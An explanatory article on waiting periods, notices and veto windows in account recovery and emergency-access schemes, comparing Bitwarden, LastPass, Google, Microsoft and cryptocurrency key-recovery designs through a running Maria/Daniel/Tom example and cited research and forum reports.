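# Waiting periods, owner notification and veto windows before fallback authority takes over

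## What happens between a claim and a handover

A delayed handover passes control of an account, an asset or an office to a substitute when the owner cannot be reached, but only after a waiting period during which the owner may refuse. Password managers, online account providers, domain name registrars and cryptocurrency wallets use versions of it, as do some legal instruments that let one person act for another. The order of events is nearly the same in all these systems, though the details vary considerably.

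Maria, for example, keeps her passwords, bank details and family photographs in an online account. She has named her brother Daniel as the person who may ask for access if something happens to her, and has set a wait of seven days. When Daniel asks for access, his request is the claim and he is the claimant. The service sends Maria a message about the request (the notice) and starts a seven-day clock (the waiting period). Maria can cancel the claim during this time, which is a veto. The veto window is the part of the waiting period in which a veto counts, and here it is the whole period. If Maria does nothing, the service opens the account to Daniel on the seventh day. This is the handover, and it makes Daniel the fallback authority, meaning the person, key or process that gains control because the owner did not object.

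In Bitwarden's password manager, a trusted contact can request emergency access. The owner can approve or deny the request, and if they do neither before the waiting period ends, the contact gets access automatically (*Request & Grant Emergency Access*). The owner sets the waiting period separately for each contact, with a minimum of one day (*Add & Manage Trusted Emergency Contacts*).

The waiting period exists because a fallback can fail in two opposite ways. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), a survey of 77 designs for recovering cryptographic keys, distinguishes two goals, safety and liveness. Safety means that nobody unauthorised can use the recovery process to take control, and it fails in a takeover, when a false claim succeeds. Liveness means that a legitimate claimant can complete the process after a loss, and it fails in a lockout, when a genuine claim is unsuccessful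 or succeeds too late to be useful. The survey found that whatever helps genuine claimants also tends to make abuse easier. Maria made this trade when she named Daniel, and the seven-day wait is an attempt to regain some of the safety she gave up.

### Why silence is ambiguous

On the seventh day, the service has only a claim, a notice that it sent, and no reply, so it can't tell which of three situations Maria is in. She may be in intensive care, which is the case she had in mind when she named Daniel. She may be on a ten-day walk in the mountains (or, if she had set a one-day wait, on a long flight). Or someone may have intercepted her notices. Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, a practitioner's guide, points out that phishing can expose a person's email and that an attacker can capture text messages by moving the phone number to another SIM card.

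Absence is hard to prove even when communications are good. Zhang, Daian and colleagues observe in *Paralysis Proofs* that an owner can easily prove presence by signing a fresh message, but absence produces no signature. They instead use a challenge on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one party to censor, and treat a missing answer after a fixed time as proof that the person is unavailable. This removes one innocent explanation for the silence, that somebody blocked the reply. It doesn't help an owner who is out on a mountain walk, because the owner still has to go and look at the challenge.

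Other designs rely on what the owner knows. *Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains*, by Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues, deals with cryptocurrency holders who have lost their signing key and so have no secret left to distinguish them from an impostor. Because the owner is usually the first to learn whether a key is gone, the scheme lets anyone claim an address and lets the holder of a working key cancel the claim. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of login and recovery methods for encrypted services, object that this assumption does not always hold. A thief knows that a device has been stolen before its owner does, and an owner who has died cannot find out.

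An owner's silence is evidence of absence only to the extent that a present owner would have replied. A week without a reply from Maria means a great deal if she usually answers within the hour, but almost nothing if she opens the account twice a year. Blackshear and colleagues mention, but do not develop, the idea of a wallet that learns how often its owner uses it so that it can distinguish normal inactivity from a lost key.

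### The four outcomes

Whether a claim is genuine and whether the owner can answer are separate questions, so there are four cases.

| | Owner can answer | Owner cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine claim** | The owner approves and the wait ends early | The claimant waits the full period, and access may come too late |
| **False claim** | The owner has the chance to veto | The takeover succeeds, seven days later than it otherwise would |

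An owner counts as able to answer only if she can do so in a form that the system accepts. Suppose that Maria has forgotten her password and is sitting next to Daniel, who has requested access. Bitwarden gives a forgotten master password as one reason to use emergency access, but an owner can approve or deny a request only if she can still log in. Maria can't, so Daniel has to wait the full week, just as he would if she were in a coma.

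When the claim is genuine and the owner is out of reach, the delay only does harm, because there is no impostor to stop. How much harm depends on what Daniel needs. A seven-day wait hardly matters if he wants photographs, but it matters very much if the account holds the list of his sister's medicines and a doctor needs it tonight.

Designers should worry most about a false claim made while the owner is absent, because the delay then only postpones the loss unless a third person notices in time. The claimant also chooses the date. Maria's brother knows when she is under anaesthetic, which a stranger normally would not, so the people best placed to time a false claim are the people an owner is likely to name. The motive need not be criminal. Blessing and colleagues describe a relative who asks for access to save the family photographs and then finds years of private messages in the same account.

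In the right-hand column of the table, the system waits and then hands over in both rows, so the delay can distinguish a false claim from a genuine one only in the left-hand column.

### What a veto needs

A veto stops a false claim only if the notice arrives, the owner recognises the claim as false, she can still act, and the system accepts her veto over the claimant's word. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the owner would stop about 66 per cent of false claims (0.9^4) and about a third would go through. These figures are invented, but they show how a system with no obviously weak part can still give mediocre protection.

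Whether a notice reaches the owner depends partly on how many channels it is sent through. Saxe recommends using every channel the user has agreed to and, if someone has changed the contact details, the old address as well. Otherwise an intruder could change the address first and receive the warning himself. By contrast, Saxe's family held shares through an online portal whose recovery process asked for his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. He used that process every year to get the tax forms, and the portal never notified the account holder.

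Getting the owner to recognise the notice is harder. A message that a recovery has begun looks like many other security messages, and experiments suggest that people often miss or ignore such notices. Maria may also take the notice for a mistake, because it names someone she trusts. Some systems count ordinary use as a veto, so the owner need not read anything. Blessing and colleagues report that Apple, whose cloud service lets a friend help an owner recover an account, tells people not to use their devices during the delay, because use would indicate that the request is not legitimate. Blackshear and colleagues similarly want any regular payment from an address to cancel a claim against it. But a thief who keeps using a stolen phone might unintentionally cancel the real owner's claim.

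An owner may need a long time to respond to a claim. The owner of a large cryptocurrency holding may keep the key offline in a vault, or split it among several people who must meet before they can use it. Blackshear and colleagues would therefore set the veto window at several months or even years. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023), which concerns the threat of quantum computers to cryptocurrencies, proposes a full year, because an owner may notice an attempted theft late or need time to gather what a proof of fraud requires. A long window does not help if the attacker first destroys the owner's key, then files a claim and waits. Blackshear and colleagues call this the key destruction attack, and suggest a second key that can only veto claims as a defence. A thief could not spend with this key, so the owner can hand out copies fairly freely.

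The last condition, that the veto prevails, is about authority. Daniel might say that the person vetoing is a burglar with Maria's laptop, so the system needs a rule for whom to believe. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues ask of every design who can approve a recovery and who can block it, and often it is whoever holds a particular credential. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018), a plain-language account of the blockchain scheme, describes a mechanical version of this rule. Partners who accuse a colleague of having disappeared must first put up a tiny coin, which she can spend at once with her own key but which they can use only after 144 blocks, or about a day. The transaction that hands over the shared fund needs that same coin, so if she spends it, the handover becomes invalid. Nobody has to weigh the partners' story against hers, but a thief with her key can veto the handover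 just as she can.

A veto may also be less final than the owner thinks. Rejecting a request in Bitwarden does not remove the contact or prevent further requests, so a persistent claimant can try again next month. Unless Maria also removes him as a contact, she has to reject every new request before the waiting period ends, because he gets access if she leaves even one unanswered.

### Owners who can be reached and owners who cannot

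All four conditions describe someone who is conscious, can be reached and has a credential. Maria set up the fallback for a time when none of this would be true of her. The design therefore best protects owners who can still act for themselves and so have the least need for the fallback.

Blessing and colleagues call a delay with notice essential for limiting illegitimate access, but they add that the guarantee fails once the owner has died. They are more critical of "break-glass" schemes, in which anyone who knows the account name can file a claim and silence counts as proof that the owner has lost access. Any acquaintance could then take over the account of someone who is dead or incapacitated, and they doubt that such a scheme could ever suit the general public. That criticism applies less to Maria's arrangement, because only Daniel can file a claim. But that protection comes from her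 choice of Daniel, and the waiting period adds almost no further protection once she is unconscious.

Penalties for false claims have the same limit, since they depend on the owner responding. In Blackshear and colleagues' scheme, a claimant pays fees into the account he claims, perhaps a tenth of its balance at the second stage, and forfeits them if the owner objects. If nobody objects, he receives the account, including his fees.

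A longer wait helps people whose absence is temporary. The walker who is away for ten days loses her account under a seven-day rule but keeps it under a fourteen-day rule if she reads her messages when she comes down. No wait is long enough for someone in a lasting coma to respond, and each added day delays a relative with a genuine claim. The best length depends on how common each case is and how much harm each error does, and a formula can express this trade-off.

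A service can also ask for evidence that a waiting period cannot provide. Apple has a separate role, the Legacy Contact, for access after death, and Blessing and colleagues note that this person must present a death certificate. Death may also change who is entitled to access. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues treat death and incapacity as different in kind from a lost key, because authority may pass to an heir, an executor, a trustee or a court. If Maria's will names her daughter as executor, Daniel's claim might be genuine while his sister is ill but false after she dies. In both cases, the service would receive the same request from Daniel and no reply from Maria.

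### Silence that blocks, and locks that come afterwards

In everything described so far, a claim succeeds if the owner doesn't respond. Under a rule of explicit approval, Daniel gets in only if Maria says yes, which blocks every claim made while she is away, genuine or false. Zhang and colleagues study the strictest form, a shared cryptocurrency wallet in which all the partners must sign each payment, so a single lost key freezes the money permanently. They cite estimates of about 4 million bitcoin lost through missing keys, against more than 980,000 stolen from exchanges. The comparison is rough, since exchanges are not the only victims of theft, but it doesn't support treating explicit approval as the cautious default. Their own design switches from one rule to the other. All three partners must normally sign, but if one fails to answer a challenge, two signatures are enough. The remaining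 two could then abscond with the money, but Zhang and colleagues accept that risk because otherwise the money would certainly be lost.

During a waiting period, the owner keeps control of the asset. A lock placed after a transfer also imposes a delay, but the recipient already has the asset and cannot yet pass it on, so a reversal can still recover it. Blackshear and colleagues describe a cryptocurrency version, the vault transaction, which holds the money for a set time while the owner can abort the payment with a separate recovery key. If a thief obtains that key too, each side can abort whatever the other attempts, and the money is stuck. Conventional finance depends less on such devices. *Phoenix* (2021), a design for one of these vaults, explains that a card company or a court can undo a fraudulent payment, whereas nobody can rewrite a blockchain.

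Reversing a handover works for money and domain names, which can go back to their owner intact, but it does little for secrets. If Daniel has only the right to view Maria's vault, she can revoke his access afterwards, but he has already read the passwords. If he has the right to take over the account, he sets a new master password when he does so, and Maria must get that password from him before she can remove him.

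## Emergency access in password managers

A password manager keeps a person's logins, notes and files in an encrypted collection called a vault, which she opens with a single master password. The company doesn't have that password, so it can't open the vault for her family if she dies or falls into a coma. Bitwarden and LastPass deal with this through emergency access, which works much like Maria's arrangement with Daniel. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption*, a security analysis of three password managers by Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey of 1,000 American consumers that put Bitwarden at 11 per cent of the market and LastPass at 10 per cent, behind only the managers that Google and Apple build into their own products.

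### Appointing a contact

Maria has to appoint Daniel while she is well, as with a power of attorney. Bitwarden's *About Emergency Access* describes a procedure in which she invites him, he accepts within five days, and she confirms him. Only Maria needs a paid plan. Daniel can't request access until she has confirmed him, so if she forgets, he may not find out until the emergency.

Maria also chooses whether Daniel gets view or takeover access. View access covers every item in her individual vault, including attachments. Takeover access replaces her master password and removes any two-step login (an extra check, such as a code from her phone). LastPass's version is closer to view access. The owner's vault appears as a folder in the contact's vault, and this folder has no automatic expiry date, according to LastPass staff in *OK - I see the folder now*, a thread on the company's forum.

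Bitwarden's help pages give no maximum wait, though *Bitwarden Legacy Planning*, a third-party guide, puts it at 90 days. LastPass' *Emergency Access* offers access "right away" or after a wait that the owner sets, and customers on its forum mention waits of 12 hours and 21 days. In *Emergency Access Custom Time*, FabiB98 asked on Bitwarden's forum for the same option of waiting a few hours or not at all. A reply explained that the software stores the wait as a whole number of days, and that a wait of less than a day would require significant changes to the server. Bitwarden's one-day minimum may therefore be as much a result of how the software was written as of any judgement about safety.

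These settings can outlast the circumstances Maria chose them for. If her subscription lapses, her contacts can still request and obtain the vault, but Bitwarden no longer lets her edit their settings. A one-day wait that she chose for a husband could still apply after the divorce. Daniel can also lose his emergency access by accident, because Bitwarden ties it to his account. He can change his email address safely, but if he deletes the account and opens another, Maria has to invite him again.

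### Notice and refusal

Bitwarden sends its notice by email, but Maria can refuse only in the settings of the web app. To log in, she needs her master password wherever she is, and her second device if she uses two-step login. The help pages mention only one email, but Bitwarden's public server code has a routine that selects pending requests for notification and records the date of the last notice, so owners probably get reminders too.

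In *Hi how does the emergency access notification work*, the LastPass customer johnjmail24 asked whether an owner could decline a request after realising that the contact's phone had been stolen. A support agent replied that LastPass emails the owner and also notifies them at every login, and that the owner can deny access at any time. The customer, who had set a 12-hour wait, wrote back that neither notice had appeared when the contact made a request. One complaint doesn't show how often notices fail, but a 12-hour wait leaves very little time to discover that one has. The question about a stolen phone matters too, because a thief with Daniel's unlocked phone could make a request that looks exactly like Daniel's.

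### How the vault key reaches the contact

Emergency access has to let Daniel open the vault without letting the company open it. Both products use public-key encryption, in which each user has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. The steps in Bitwarden are as follows.

1. Maria's app generates a random vault key, k, which protects everything in her vault. The app encrypts k with another key that it derives from her master password, so Maria normally needs her password to recover k.
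2. Daniel's app generates his pair of keys. Bitwarden's server stores his public key openly and his private key in encrypted form, which he can unlock only with his own master password.
3. When Maria confirms Daniel as her contact, her app encrypts k with his public key. The result is c = Enc(Daniel's public key, k), and the app sends c to the server.
4. The server stores c and does not give it to Daniel.
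5. When Maria approves a request, or the wait ends without a refusal, the server sends c to Daniel. His app computes k = Dec(Daniel's private key, c), and k opens the vault.

Bitwarden can't read the vault in the meantime, because it has c but can't unlock Daniel's private key. Neither formula contains a date, so Daniel's private key would decrypt c on the first day just as well as on the seventh. He has to wait only because the server has not yet sent him c.

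Bitwarden says it stores the encrypted key with the invitation and delivers it when the owner approves the request or the waiting period ends. According to comments in Bitwarden's server code, the reply to a takeover request includes the encrypted key. The same database record holds the encrypted key, the wait in days and the date of the request, so the server enforces the delay by comparing dates. LastPass likewise says it stores data encrypted for the contact and releases it after the waiting period, and it was already using much of the same wording in 2016.

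### What follows from a delay that the server enforces

Daniel and a dishonest employee who has only c could together skip the wait without Maria being notified, though neither could do it alone. A thief who copied the whole database would have both c and Daniel's encrypted private key, and could open Maria's vault without filing a request by guessing Daniel's master password. Her vault is then only as safe as the weaker of the two master passwords. Bitwarden sets no limit on the number of contacts, and each one Maria adds gives a thief another password to try to guess.

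A malicious server could also bypass the delay when the owner appoints an emergency contact. Scarlata and colleagues found 12 attacks that a malicious server could carry out against Bitwarden users, 7 against LastPass users and 6 against Dashlane users. Most of them recover passwords. The attacks they list target other features, such as sharing and account recovery within companies, but several exploit a step that emergency access also contains, in which a user's app requests someone else's public key from the server and accepts whatever key it receives. In one attack on Bitwarden, a user accepts an invitation to join a group, the server substitutes its own public key for the group's, and the user's app encrypts the vault key with it, so the server can decrypt the vault key. If a server did the same when Maria confirmed Daniel as her emergency contact, it could read her vault that day.

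Bitwarden's defence is a fingerprint phrase, a series of words computed from Daniel's public key. Before confirming him, Maria is supposed to check with him that the phrase on her screen matches his. This protects her only if she checks by an independent route, such as a phone call, rather than just clicking the button. Scarlata and colleagues found no way to make such a check in LastPass's sharing feature, and LastPass's explanation of emergency access doesn't mention one. The researchers think most users are unlikely targets for such attacks, and Bitwarden had addressed several of them before publication. LastPass told the researchers that it does not generally design against a malicious server but uses other controls to reduce the risk.

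Cryptographers have designed puzzles that take a computer a roughly predictable time to solve. Maria's app could enforce the delay mathematically by locking her key inside one and giving Daniel the puzzle, but she could not then stop him from solving it. A veto requires somebody who still has the key and can refuse to hand it over, so an owner who wants a veto has to trust that party.

### Two requests under the same setting

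Suppose Maria has given view access to Daniel and to Tom, a former partner whom she named when they lived together and never removed. Both have the same waiting period.

In the first case, a car hits Maria on a Monday and she is unconscious for two weeks. Daniel requests emergency access that day because he needs her bank password to pay her rent by Friday. In the second case, Maria leaves on a Monday for a ten-day trek with no phone signal. Tom has seen her plans online and requests access as she sets off.

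| Wait | Daniel, while Maria is in hospital | Tom, while Maria is trekking |
|---|---|---|
| **1 day** | Gets the password on Tuesday and pays on time | Reads the vault on Tuesday, nine days before Maria can see the email |
| **7 days** | Gets the password three days after the rent was due | Reads the vault three days before Maria returns |
| **30 days** | Maria is probably awake before he gets access | Maria returns with 20 days left to refuse |

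The seven-day wait fails in both cases because it is too long for the rent and too short for the trek. Let a be the number of days before Maria can read the notice and log in to refuse Tom, and let d be the most days Daniel can wait. A wait of W days gives the right result in both cases only if a < W ≤ d. With a = 10 and d = 4, no such W exists. If Maria were staying in hotels and checking her email every evening, a would be less than one and any setting from one to four days would work, though one day would be risky if she had a long flight.

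Each contact can have a different wait, so Maria could set one day for Daniel and thirty for Tom. The longer wait helps if she doubted Tom from the start, but if her doubts came later, she would do better to remove him.

A single wait covers the whole vault, but Daniel needs the bank password this week and could wait months for the rest. Maria could also share the bank login with him now and set a thirty-day wait on everything else. LastPass advises people who only want to share particular logins to use a shared folder instead of emergency access. Daniel would then have the bank login all the time, and Maria would get no notice or chance to veto before he used it. For the rest of the vault, a month's wait is usually easier to bear after a death than during an illness, and the cryptocurrency wallet Bitkey makes heirs wait much longer.

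The type of access matters as much as the length of the wait. If Tom had takeover access and a seven-day wait, Maria would come home locked out of her own vault and need his help to get back in. Daniel needs only view access to pay the rent. Even if Maria had forgotten her master password, he could read her logins out to her while she set up a new account. Takeover access would be more convenient for an honest contact, but it would also give a dishonest one much more power.

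### Owners who don't notice

Tom might succeed even if Maria never left home, because she could miss the notification. Blessing and colleagues warn that delay schemes "rely heavily on users' attentiveness" and on the assumption that people check their accounts regularly.

Ordinary use of a Bitwarden vault does not cancel a request, so this assumption can fail even for someone who uses the password manager every day. Maria could log in to her bank through Bitwarden every morning for a week, overlook one email, and lose the vault to Tom on the seventh day, even though her activity on the server would have been ample evidence that she was alive and well. LastPass's notice at each login, when it works, at least reaches the owner while she is using the product.

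Blessing and colleagues suggest requiring several contacts to agree before any of them gets access, a partial remedy that does not depend on Maria's attention. Tom would then have to persuade Daniel. Bitwarden's contacts each act alone, so naming more of them makes it more likely that somebody can help in an emergency, but also that somebody will abuse the right.

### Starting from inactivity instead of a request

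Google's Inactive Account Manager acts after an account has been idle for a set period, without anyone having to claim access. Maria sets the period and chooses up to ten people to notify or to receive data. *Google Protects Your Accounts* (Heft-Luthy, 2021) lists periods of 3, 6, 12 and 18 months, and Digital Death Directory's *Google*, a University of Manitoba page updated in May 2026, still gives a range of 3 to 18 months. Google sends warnings to Maria's phone and email starting a month before the deadline, and Techlicious reports that it sends several. On the three-month setting, she would therefore hear nothing for two months and then have one month to react.

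Maria doesn't have to read the warnings, because using her account is enough to prevent the handover. According to Google's *About Inactive Account Manager*, the company looks at sign-ins, recent activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android phones. This removes most of the danger from Tom, because he can't start the waiting period and so can't time it to her holiday. A ten-day trek is also far too short for the account to count as inactive. Google doesn't tell the contacts that Maria has chosen them until the period has run out. It then checks the contact's identity through a phone number that she supplied, so that somebody who intercepts the email can't download the data.

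Google also lets Maria give Daniel her photographs but withhold her mail. Bitwarden's view access doesn't allow this, because Daniel receives one key that opens everything. But Google's arrangement doesn't help with the rent, because Daniel can't request access and would have to wait at least three months. If Maria returns after the deadline, signing in resets the timer and ends her contacts' access, but they keep anything they have already downloaded.

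Inactivity is also an imperfect sign of absence. Maria might switch email providers and forget her plan, in which case Google would send her old mail to Daniel while she was still healthy. The handover could also be delayed after her death if Google counted an Android phone left charging on her desk as activity. Google does not explain how it weighs the different signals. If Maria has asked Google to delete the account, her contacts have three months to download their share first. If she has made no plan, Google reserves the right to delete the account after two years of inactivity.

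## Recovery delays at Google and Microsoft

Most people who file a claim on an online account say they are its owner and have forgotten a password or lost a phone. Bitwarden knows in advance that Daniel may ask for Maria's vault, but anyone can start Google's or Microsoft's recovery process by entering Maria's address and claiming to be her. Both companies make some of these claimants wait while they warn the contacts already on the account. Google varies the wait with the risk it sees in the request, while Microsoft has a fixed wait of 30 days.

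### Google's security hold

Google may place an account recovery request on a security hold if something about it looks unusual. Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* describes the hold as a delay between the request and its processing. During the hold, Google notifies the account owner through their recovery details and any other contact information they have provided. If someone else made the request, the owner can deny it and secure the account.

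An older Google guide, *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*, gives a delay of 6 hours to 30 days. By March 2026, Google's help page gave only "a few hours or a number of days", depending on risk factors. A claimant can't tell from this how long she might be locked out, which makes it harder to decide whether to set up a new email address while she waits.

The older guide also describes a second kind of veto, in which Google cancels the request if the owner logs in successfully during the hold. But many people stay signed in for months and rarely log in again, and Google recommends staying signed in to avoid recovery delays. Google does not explain whether ordinary use of a device that is already signed in also counts, or how it treats a hijacker who has the password and logs in every day while the real owner is trying to recover the account.

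The owner's silence has less effect at Google than at Bitwarden, where it is enough to give Daniel the vault. According to the older guide, Google sends the claimant a password reset link at the end of the hold only if it has decided that she is the owner. Maria could wait for weeks and still be refused. The link expires after seven days, so she could also miss it if she is away.

If she gets home during the hold to a laptop she normally signs in on, she can go through recovery again, and Google says this may improve her chances or speed things up. The main advantage of a variable wait is that Google, unlike Bitwarden, can set a short wait for a request from a familiar laptop and a long one for a request from an unfamiliar country. The real owner can often find more evidence over several days, while a distant stranger usually can't.

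But someone in Maria's household can supply the same evidence. If Tom still lived with her, he could make a request from her laptop on her home network, and it might look more genuine than a request Maria made from the library. A wait based on risk works only as well as the signals used to tell genuine claims from false ones, and outsiders can't easily judge Google's signals because the company doesn't list them.

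### Why stronger protection can lengthen the wait

Google warns that an owner who has turned on 2-Step Verification (two-step login) may have to wait longer to recover an account. It doesn't explain why, but the longer wait makes sense because recovery bypasses the normal login. A successful false claim gets a thief past one check if Maria has only a password, and past two if she also has to confirm each login on her phone. A thief will use whichever route is easiest, so quick recovery would undo most of the second step's protection.

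An owner with two-step login has often stored backup codes or registered a second device, so a claimant who can't produce either is a little more suspicious than one who never set them up. But some owners lose everything in a burglary or house fire, and they then wait longest because they were careful. Google advises owners to store backup codes safely or add a security key (a small device that proves identity) so that they don't need the recovery process.

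Microsoft warns that an owner with two-step verification who loses a contact method may need 30 days to get back in and may even lose the account, so it recommends registering three methods. If such an owner loses every method, the recovery form will not work, and Microsoft says it cannot help.

### Microsoft's 30-day hold

Each Microsoft account has security info, which consists of the email addresses, phone numbers and other methods Microsoft uses to verify the user's identity. A user who loses access to all of these, for example by changing phone numbers after closing an old mailbox, can ask to replace them, but according to Microsoft's *What does "Security info change is still pending" mean?*, the change takes 30 days. Throughout that period, Microsoft sends notifications to the old phone number or email address. The information on the account does not change during the wait, according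 to Microsoft's *Removing a sign-in verification method*.

While she waits, Maria can still use most of the account, including reading her Outlook mail, opening most files in OneDrive (Microsoft's online storage), buying from the Microsoft Store and managing her subscriptions. She can't change her password, update her credit card, edit the account's alternative names, use parental controls or open OneDrive's more heavily protected vault. If two-step verification was on, she can't do any of these things, including read her mail. Google may lengthen the wait for a better-protected account, whereas Microsoft keeps it at 30 days but restricts the account more.

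These restrictions mostly stop a thief from taking permanent control of the account. They protect privacy much less, because a thief who already has Maria's password could read her mail for the whole month if she doesn't use two-step verification. For an honest owner who can still sign in with the password, the hold is mainly an inconvenience.

Two-step verification can make the delay far worse. According to an answer in *my account is blocked*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, an owner who has lost the old authenticator app, the old phone and every trusted device has no way around the hold. That owner's BitLocker key, which unlocks an encrypted Windows disk, was stored in the same account, so the laptop's files were also out of reach for the month, even though the dispute was only about who owned an online account.

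A fixed month has one clear advantage over Google's hold. Maria would be back from her trek in time to respond to a false claim, whatever Microsoft thought of the claimant. If Google's hold lasted six hours, it would end before her first night in the mountains, and she would depend on Google's judgement of the claim.

### Who can cancel

Advisers on Microsoft's forum have given conflicting answers about whether anyone can cancel the 30-day process. Park (2025), in *Security info replacement*, wrote that she had started it by accident when she typed her student email address, thinking Microsoft would send a login code there. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff told her that nobody could cancel the process once it had begun. Other advisers have told users that a hijacker could cancel it.

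According to Microsoft's support page, the person who made the change can cancel it by signing in, opening the notice about the pending change and choosing to cancel, but must be able to use the security details that the change would remove. If someone else made the change, the owner can report it through a separate link in the same window. The moderator may therefore have been wrong about the general rule but right about Park, who had no practical way to cancel because she wasn't receiving codes at her old address and couldn't log in.

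A claimant can also use the old security details to end the wait early. In *Changing security information on my outlook/microsoft account* (2023), a user quotes a warning that Microsoft sent to an old Gmail address. The warning included a button to bypass the waiting period by using the existing security info, and another forum member confirmed that the message was genuine. Whoever controls the old mailbox can therefore block a replacement or make it take effect immediately, which is sensible as long as that person is the owner.

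### When the hijacker's details are already on the account

Lo (2026), in *Account linked to hacker's email and can't be changed*, describes a hijacker taking over Lo's Microsoft account and linking an email address to it. Lo got back in through the recovery form and changed the password, but could not remove the hijacker's address for 30 days. Lo realised that the hijacker could use this time to cancel the request and change the password again.

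An independent adviser on the forum agreed, writing that if the hijacker cancelled the request, Lo would have to make a new one and hope that the hijacker did not notice. But Microsoft sends its warnings to the old security details to make sure that whoever holds them notices the request, and in Lo's case those details included the hijacker's address.

The table compares an ordinary theft with Lo's situation, again using Maria as the owner.

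| | A thief tries to replace Maria's details | Maria tries to replace the thief's details |
|---|---|---|
| **Receives the warning** | Maria | The thief |
| **Can cancel the change** | Maria | The thief |
| **Has to wait 30 days** | The thief | Maria |

The delay protects whoever is on record as the owner when the waiting period starts. Microsoft applies the same rule in both columns, but in the right-hand column the person on record is not the rightful owner and still gets the veto.

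Other users report that hijackers took advantage of this. In *Trying to recover an account*, DeBree (2026) describes getting an account back but being unable to remove the hijacker's email address, then losing the account again the next day. In *Account Recovery Is Broken. Locked Out After "Successful" Recovery*, Botas (2026) describes filling in the recovery form twice a day for a week before it worked. Less than 24 hours later, someone had changed the password and replaced the security email with another unfamiliar address. These complaints are unverified and can't show how common the problem is, but they are consistent with Microsoft's published rules and with each other.

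Botas asked how the address could change overnight if such changes take 30 days. Balaji VG (2026), in *Why do I need to wait a month*, asked much the same question about a hijacker who had removed the owner's email and phone number without waiting. An adviser replied that the delay stops hijackers from locking out real owners, but didn't explain how this hijacker had avoided it. Most likely, the wait applies only to people who can't verify themselves with the details on record. A hijacker who has broken into the owner's mailbox can receive a code there, pass the check and immediately replace all those details, leaving the owner unable to pass it.

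An account owner who responds quickly to a notice may still be too late. In *Hacker with rambler.ru email stole my account without warning*, a parent reports that a hijacker took only seconds to reset the password on a child's account and remove all the security info. Microsoft sent several emails and the family responded within an hour, but the changes had already taken effect and the family could no longer veto them.

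Passing Microsoft's recovery form lets a claimant set a new password but does not immediately replace the account's security details, so a hijacker's address stays on the account for a time after an owner like Lo passes. The form is not very strong evidence of ownership. It asks about contacts, exact email subject lines, old passwords and the serial number of an Xbox, among other things, and a former partner could know many of the answers. Microsoft tells claimants that wrong guesses don't count against them and that friends may help. It allows two attempts a day and replies within 24 hours to whatever working address the claimant gives. If passing the form also removed the existing security details at once, Tom could lock Maria out permanently in a day.

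Microsoft has since extended the waiting period to ordinary removals. According to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*, a removed verification method now keeps working for 30 days, and anyone signed in to the account's security page can cancel the removal. This answers part of Balaji VG's complaint, because a hijacker can no longer cut off the owner's phone number immediately, but it also delays the owner's removal of the hijacker's email address. For a month, each may be able to cancel the other's removals, much like a thief and an owner who both hold the recovery key to a cryptocurrency vault.

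Microsoft allows up to ten verification methods on an account and suggests including a partner or family member who could get into it in an emergency. If Maria added Daniel's email address, he could receive security codes without filing a claim or waiting. He would also receive the warning if a thief tried to replace all her details while she was in hospital. Many delay schemes lack a second person who can respond when the owner can't. However, Daniel would have more power than a Bitwarden contact has, and so would Tom if Maria had added him years ago and forgotten.

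### How quickly hijackers and owners act

The best measurements of these attacks come from Google and are now old. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014) studied "manual hijacking", in which people rather than automated programs break into accounts and look for ways to make money from them. Manual hijacking was rare, at about nine cases a day per million active Google users in 2012 and 2013, but it harmed each victim more than automated attacks did.

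In November 2012, the researchers submitted one invented login to each of 200 phishing pages that asked for Google passwords. They then watched Google's logs to see when someone first tried each decoy login. Hijackers tried 20 per cent of the decoys within 30 minutes and 50 per cent within 7 hours. They never tried some of them, possibly because a provider had already shut down the phishing page or the mailbox that collected the passwords.

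Once inside a real account, a hijacker spent an average of 3 minutes deciding whether it was worth exploiting. If it looked promising, he spent another 15 to 20 minutes searching the mail and finding ways to make money, often by writing to the victim's friends with a story about a robbery abroad. A hold on recovery can't prevent this, because a hijacker who has the password doesn't need to file a claim. He could also finish reading the mail before the owner responded, even if the owner answered every notice within the hour. The delay is more useful against the robbery scam, which usually needed at least two rounds of emails over a day or two and so gave the hijacker a reason to keep the owner out.

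The researchers also took a random sample of 5,000 accounts that Google had returned to their owners after hijackings in November 2012. They report that 22 per cent of the owners regained their accounts within an hour and 50 per cent within 13 hours. They attribute the fastest recoveries to the warnings that Google sent by text message or to a second email address. However, they measured the time from when Google's systems flagged the account as hijacked, which could be some time after the break-in, to when the owner began the recovery process. The figures therefore reflect how fast owners reacted more than how long they were locked out.

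The sample also leaves out the people for whom a veto works worst. It includes only accounts that were returned to their owners, which excludes anyone who failed to recover an account, never noticed the theft or died. The study also excluded hijackers who knew the victim personally or had physical access to the victim's devices, so it doesn't cover most of what Tom might do. These omissions probably make owners look faster and safer than they are. Yet even in this favourable group, half the owners took 13 hours or more to start recovery, so a 6-hour hold would have ended before they acted. The same times can be used, with caution, to calculate how long a wait should be.

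### Hijackers who interfere with notices

A notice can fail to reach an account's owner because a hijacker has changed where it goes. Benko and colleagues compared 600 hijackings from October 2011 with 575 from November 2012 and found that hijackers often changed the account's recovery options, such as the second email address, phone number and secret question. The rate fell from 60 per cent in the first sample to 21 per cent in the second. Among cases in which the hijacker had changed the password, the share involving mass deletion of the victim's email fell from 46 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

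The researchers say hijackers made fewer changes to accounts because Google had begun to let owners restore deleted mail, contacts and settings, which left hijackers with less to gain. In 2012 some hijackers had also tried to lock victims out by registering their own phones for two-step verification, but they soon gave up. By the time of the study, Google's clean-up after a hijacking included resetting account options to their original state. This would have helped Lo more than any change in the length of the wait. However, the company has to work out when the hijacker got in, because restoring settings saved even an hour after that would bring back the hijacker's address.

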